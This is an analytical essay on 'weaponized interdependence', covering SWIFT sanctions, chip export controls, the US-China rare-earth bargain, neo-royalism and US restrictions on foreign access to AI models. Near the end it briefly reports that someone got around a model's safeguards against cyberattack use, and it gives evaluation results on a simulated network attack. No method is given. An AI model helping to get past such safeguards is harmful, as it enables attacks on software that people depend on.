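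In *Constructing a global panopticon*, Heath (2025) complains that legal scholars have mostly borrowed the phrase "weaponized interdependence" as a label for the growing use of sanctions and trade restrictions. He goes back to the history of SWIFT and finds that law helped at critical points to make the network usable as a weapon, through processes such as "herding" and "legibility". This seems to fit an episode that Farrell and Newman also mention, SWIFT's refusal in the 1990s to admit the French post office, La Poste, which ran a banking business. The European Commission concluded in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly, and SWIFT changed its membership rules. Even more institutions then came to depend on the network, so European competition officials had helped to enlarge the archive that the US Treasury searched four years later.

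Heath's research corrects the impression that markets create hubs and governments get involved afterward. The correction is consistent with Newman's earlier work, much of which is about rules that shape markets.

### Does the coercion work?

According to the 2019 article, states that control hubs can "compel policy change, and deter unwanted actions". Drezner doubts that they succeed more often than states using older kinds of sanctions. Control of a hub lets a government act without allies and at little cost to itself, so it will try coercion more often. But the target still has to choose between giving in and holding out, and that choice depends mostly on what the government demands. As of 2021, American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although the threat of penalties had worked on companies in allied European countries.

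Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, repeats the judgment that the United States coerces more and gets no more in return. He cites his own 2019 article for the claim that the success rate has hardly changed, which is weak evidence about recent years. Success rates also leave out cases in which a government changes course because it fears sanctions that are never imposed.

His comparison of two rounds of pressure on Iran is more persuasive. Before 2015 the United States worked with its allies and confined the talks to the nuclear program. In 2018 it acted largely alone and made twelve demands, eight of them about other matters. The memorandum that the United States and Iran reached in June 2026 gave Washington less than the 2015 agreement had. American control of the financial hubs was much the same throughout. Newman had drawn a similar lesson by the spring of 2020, when he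 said in Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020) that such tools have to be part of a diplomatic plan, or allies "might just not be there" later.

Russia is the hardest case for anyone who expects control of hubs to deter aggression. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT and the dollar and froze much of the central bank's reserves. According to *The War in Ukraine*, a study that uses game theory, Vladimir Putin knew that the West had promised severe sanctions and invaded anyway. Farrell and Newman (2022), in *Weak Links in Finance and Supply Chains are Easily Weaponized*, wrote that nobody had expected a response on this scale. These accounts can both be true, since Putin may have heard the threat and not believed it. If so, deterrence failed because the threat lacked credibility, which depends more on politics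 than on networks. But a lack of credibility cannot explain why Russia did not withdraw once it had felt the sanctions.

### How long hubs last

Farrell and Newman thought this power might not last, and Farrell told Krugman that the situation was "not an equilibrium". States stay in a network while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and each use of a hub as a weapon adds to the drawbacks. Farrell and Newman expected targets to protect themselves, retaliate or build alternatives. They thought the greatest danger to the United States would come from its European allies, who control important hubs or could create them.

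Nölke (2022) found that the growing use of SWIFT for sanctions was encouraging Russia and China to roll out their own systems. After 2018 European governments set up a separate channel for trade with Iran, although many European companies left Iran anyway. Yet in July 2026 Drezner counted only 194 direct participants in China's payment system, CIPS, compared with more than 11,500 member institutions in SWIFT. The comparison overstates the gap, because many other banks use CIPS through a direct participant, but the gap is still very large. Newman's explanation in 2020 was that the euro and the renminbi both have institutional handicaps that make banks prefer the dollar.

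Even where rival networks are growing, American overuse of existing hubs may not be the reason. The historian Harold James argues in the 2021 volume that hegemons used to fall by overextending themselves and now fall by overusing their hubs. Stuster replies that a rising China would want its own networks however gently the United States behaved, because the United States could still cut it off. The two explanations predict much the same behavior, and the evidence so far does not show which is right.

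The theory is also vague about timing. Banks staying with SWIFT can be read as lock-in and banks leaving as backlash, so almost any outcome can seem to confirm the theory. Farrell and Newman acknowledge that they cannot predict exactly what rivals will do. Russia's gas pipelines show how quickly countries can reduce their dependence on a network once they have a strong enough reason. Before 2022, American, European and Russian officials all thought the pipelines gave Moscow lasting power over Europe. Within a year of the invasion of Ukraine, Europe had found other suppliers for much of its gas, and Russia could not find other buyers for all the gas Europe had stopped buying.

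## Chip export controls, AI and Newman's recent views

Europe could replace Russian gas because many other countries sell it, but a country that loses access to advanced chips has far fewer alternatives. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell most of the software that engineers use to design such chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the smallest features on silicon, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the finished chips. Even Nvidia, the American company whose chips power most of the leading AI models, relies on a single Taiwanese manufacturer, according to Politics and Rights Review's *The AI Chip War* (2026).

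Chips became a chokepoint for a different reason than SWIFT did. Banks join SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas chip designers go to TSMC because a leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and very few companies know how to run one. Chips therefore fit Farrell and Newman's account of chokepoints better than their account of how networks grow. In both cases, a challenger needs many years to catch up.

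The United States also needs jurisdiction, because TSMC and ASML are foreign companies. It gets this through export controls, legal limits on selling or transferring specified goods, software or knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Under its "foreign direct product rule", American law can cover a chip made abroad if the factory used American software or equipment, and nearly every advanced factory does. In the terms Newman used in his work on privacy, the rule gives Washington the regulatory capacity to use its central position.

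### From Huawei to the rare-earth bargain

In May 2019 the Trump administration barred American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, without a license, but Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC. In 2020 BIS blocked those sales by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying it. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, though part of the drop came from its sale of a phone brand. Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) quotes an official who called weaponized interdependence "a beautiful thing".

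In October 2022, the Biden administration extended the approach from one company to all of China, restricting sales of the chips best suited to training AI and of much of the equipment for making them. Miller has said that "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*.

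In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which covered the entire world. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would get preferential access to chips, countries under an American arms embargo would get almost none, and all others would face caps on imported computing power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) saw the rule as an attempt to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries. Allies in the middle group objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

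By then China had shown that it had a chokepoint too. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in car motors and missiles. When American tariffs on Chinese goods rose above 100 percent in April 2025, China began to require export licenses for several rare earths and for magnets containing them. A speaker in the Hoover Institution's *Chokepoints and supply chain vulnerabilities* explained that counter-tariffs alone would have given Beijing little leverage, because China buys relatively little from the United States. But carmakers needed the magnets. Washington retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. In June China agreed to approve rare-earth exports, and in return the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July Washington also let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier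 controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to the magnets.

### "The Weaponized World Economy"

Farrell and Newman began their *Foreign Affairs* cover essay, *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), with this bargain. They argue that the United States is no longer the only country able to use chokepoints. Its economic coercion encouraged others to imitate it and to retaliate, and China studied American methods and built its own export control system. Rivals are also building their own "stacks", sets of technologies and services that depend on and reinforce one another. Farrell and Newman think China may bring other countries under its influence, particularly through energy technology.

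They compare this with the spread of nuclear weapons, to which the United States responded by rethinking its strategy and building expert institutions. The second Trump administration, they write, is instead weakening the agencies that supply analysis and coordinate policy, while damaging the hubs that remain under American control. They want Washington to rebuild that expertise, use economic weapons more sparingly and seek agreed limits with other powers. Such limits would be harder to police than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a ministry can cut off a supply simply by processing licenses slowly.

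The claim about imitation has held up well. In October 2025, two months after the essay appeared, China announced that it would require licenses even for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This requirement closely resembled the foreign direct product rule. China suspended most of the October measures in November as part of a truce.

American policy in November 2026 complicates the claim about lost expertise. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had been renting them over the internet from data centers in other countries. A new rule, in force since November 19, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*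 (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, its leading product in 2023, would reach that threshold. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and formally removes most of the diffusion rule.

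The rule is so technical that a government that had lost its expertise could hardly have written it. According to BIS (2026), however, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, not the bureau's own staff. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. If these reports are right, the expertise survived somewhere in the government, but the agencies were fighting over policy rather than coordinating it, which was one of Farrell and Newman's complaints.

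The rule also shows how closely the two effects can depend on each other, because Washington has to know who is renting before it can cut off Chinese renters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes enforcement as increasingly dependent on "timely, granular insight" and asks whether intelligence agencies are now best placed to supply it.

### Neo-royalism

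*The Weaponized World Economy* treats the Trump administration's conduct mainly as bad strategy. In *Further Back to the Future* (2025), Stacie Goddard of Wellesley College and Newman consider the possibility that the administration isn't pursuing a national strategy at all. They begin by asking why, if Trump wanted to maximize American power against rivals, he would seek deals with Russia and China while threatening Canada and Denmark, and why so many negotiations would benefit his family and associates.

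Their answer is neo-royalism, which they contrast with two other kinds of world order. In a Westphalian order, legally equal sovereign states compete for power. A liberal order adds shared rules and institutions meant to bring peace and prosperity. In a neo-royalist order, the main actors are "cliques", small networks of political, financial and military elites around a ruler. Cliques want a lasting hierarchy with themselves at the top. They maintain it by extracting money and displays of deference, and justify it by claiming the ruler is exceptional.

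Goddard and Newman describe tariffs as a means of extraction. High rates give governments and companies a reason to offer something for an exemption, and arbitrary threats increase the demand for protection. They cite the aircraft that Qatar's royal family gave Trump and a $1.5 billion Trump Organization development in Vietnam that reportedly bypassed normal permitting. They also cite Nvidia's agreement to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from certain sales in China in return for better access to that market.

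Other leaders, such as Silvio Berlusconi and Narendra Modi, have governed through personal circles, but Goddard and Newman think only Trump can turn this style into a world order, because he can draw on the dollar system and American military power. In his slides for a December 2025 talk, *Global Governance in Times of International Order Transformation*, Newman connects this argument to his older theory with the phrase "Weaponized Interdependence for Parochial Concerns". This changes how targets are likely to respond. A country may spend years building an alternative to a hostile state's hubs, but if it faces a clique, it might get relief sooner with a gift or a business deal.

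The Nvidia example only partly supports the theory. The money was to go to the Treasury rather than to Trump's family, so one could also see the agreement as an unusual tax. Goddard and Newman reply, in effect, that such deals make companies personally dependent on the president wherever the money goes. The November 2026 rule is harder for them to explain, because it hurt Nvidia's customers despite the agreement. But Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Someone selling exemptions would want that discretion. A theory that fits both the favor and its withdrawal needs more precise predictions before anyone can test it. Goddard and Newman say that prediction is not their goal and that neo-royalism is one contender among several.

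### The case for strict controls

If chip controls are working, following Farrell and Newman's advice to show restraint could mean losing some of their benefits. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, thinks they are working. In Covington's *China stands to close gap in tech race with relaxed US controls* (2026), he says that Chinese chipmakers are "a couple of generations behind" and that controls on chipmaking tools have limited their ability to catch up. He is defending his own policy, but Rhodium Group also expects a wide gap in 2027, with at least six times as much computing power in the United States as Chinese companies can access.

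The case for controls also depends on how fast AI will advance. If AI systems can soon build better successors without human help, a short lead could become decisive, and a backlash that takes decades would matter much less. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that selling China the best chips is like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race".

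Farrell, writing without Newman, has criticized this reasoning. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he described a "New Washington Consensus" that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is close, that whoever gets it first will probably win, and that chips let America slow China down. He doubted that such AI was imminent and suspected that future technologies would be harder to control than officials believed. Newman does not appear to have endorsed or rejected these doubts in print. His recent comments are more about who controls technology than about what it will be able to do. He told Krugman that the world's key platforms are centralized, often American, and within reach of American law. In their article, he and Goddard discuss technology executives as members of Trump's circle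 and note a belief among some "techno-optimists" that business-led monarchs should replace democracy.

AI has advanced quickly since Farrell wrote in August 2025, which makes the bet behind the controls look better. In December 2026 Rhodium Group judged that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet possible but might be near. CFR's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that in the same week the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI. Farrell and Newman's joint argument does not depend on slow progress in AI, but they give more weight to long-term drawbacks than someone who expects the next few years to be decisive would.

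The other disagreement is over whether controls speed up China's own chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has long argued that they do. Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much this matters by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies. If Washington takes a deal-making approach, the American lead peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5 to 1, or to 3 to 1 if China succeeds in expanding chip production. If Washington enforces strict controls, the lead reaches 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly.

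For any given level of Chinese production, then, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But if the controls themselves cause Chinese production to grow quickly, the US lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1, the same as under deal-making with slow Chinese growth. Even then, strict controls would have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027.

It isn't clear that easing controls would slow China's efforts much. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that even when Washington permits sales, as it has with Nvidia's H200, Beijing can approve imports selectively or require companies to buy Chinese chips as well. Chinese companies already run finished AI models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this shows that China can replace Nvidia for some purposes but not all.

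Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the main problem is that Washington has not enforced its controls properly. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a license, because it was nominally a Singapore company. American rules still allow sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States. McGuire welcomes the November rule and expects Congress to pass further measures, including a ban on selling China any of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines. Analysts at Chatham House doubt that hardware controls are enough on their own. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such controls will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. But most supporters of controls hope only to slow China down, and the computing gap suggests that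 this is achievable.

### Europe and access to AI models

As a rival, China would probably want its own technology anyway. In 2019, Farrell and Newman most feared a backlash from Europe, and they returned to that concern in an April 2025 essay, *The Brewing Transatlantic Tech War*. They warned American technology companies that moving close to Trump risked losing them the European market. Europeans had noticed, for instance, that American officials suggested cutting Ukraine off from Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, to influence negotiations with Russia. In July, their WIRED article *The Enshittification of American Power* made a related argument about allies. Its title borrows Cory Doctorow's word for the way online platforms get worse once their users depend on them.

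American providers account for two-thirds of cloud services in the European Union. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* imagines Washington ordering them to cut off Denmark in a confrontation over Greenland. Farrell and Newman thought another danger was getting less attention, that European judges could stop companies from sending data to the United States. Companies can send Europeans' data there only because of an agreement that relies partly on a small American oversight board, and Trump had fired most of its members. European politicians might be reluctant to act, but privacy activists could go to court. The argument goes back to Newman's early work, in which independent authorities could act when governments would not. The courts have so far been more cautious than Farrell and Newman suggested. In September 2025 the European Union's General Court rejected a challenge to the agreement,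 though the French politician who brought it appealed.

In June 2026 the United States did cut off its allies, though from AI models rather than cloud services. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes what happened. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Someone had reportedly found a way around the safeguards against using the models to find and attack software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone, and some businesses lost access mid-task. On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for the more specialized model. International access to the more widely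 used model returned on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, apply Farrell and Newman's theory to this episode. They call the directive "a chokepoint being closed", with a few companies and their cloud infrastructure acting as the network hub. They also think the reaction fits the theory, since foreign governments and businesses began looking for other suppliers. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where America's ability to deny its GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

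The directive showed that Washington can cut off foreign users within days, but it is less clearly a case of weaponized interdependence. Washington made no demand of any foreign government, so it was not trying to coerce one, and the harm to allies seems to have been a side effect of a hurried security measure. Woodward and Rogoyski's evidence also concerns only the chokepoint effect. They define the panopticon effect but give no example of a government collecting what foreigners type into AI models, although the companies' servers would be an obvious source.

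How much power this gives the United States depends on the alternatives. Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run, and no one can switch off a copy already on a user's own machines. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried one of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5, so users who switch to Chinese models still lose a good deal of capability. They may also come to depend on China instead of the United States, because Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future models.
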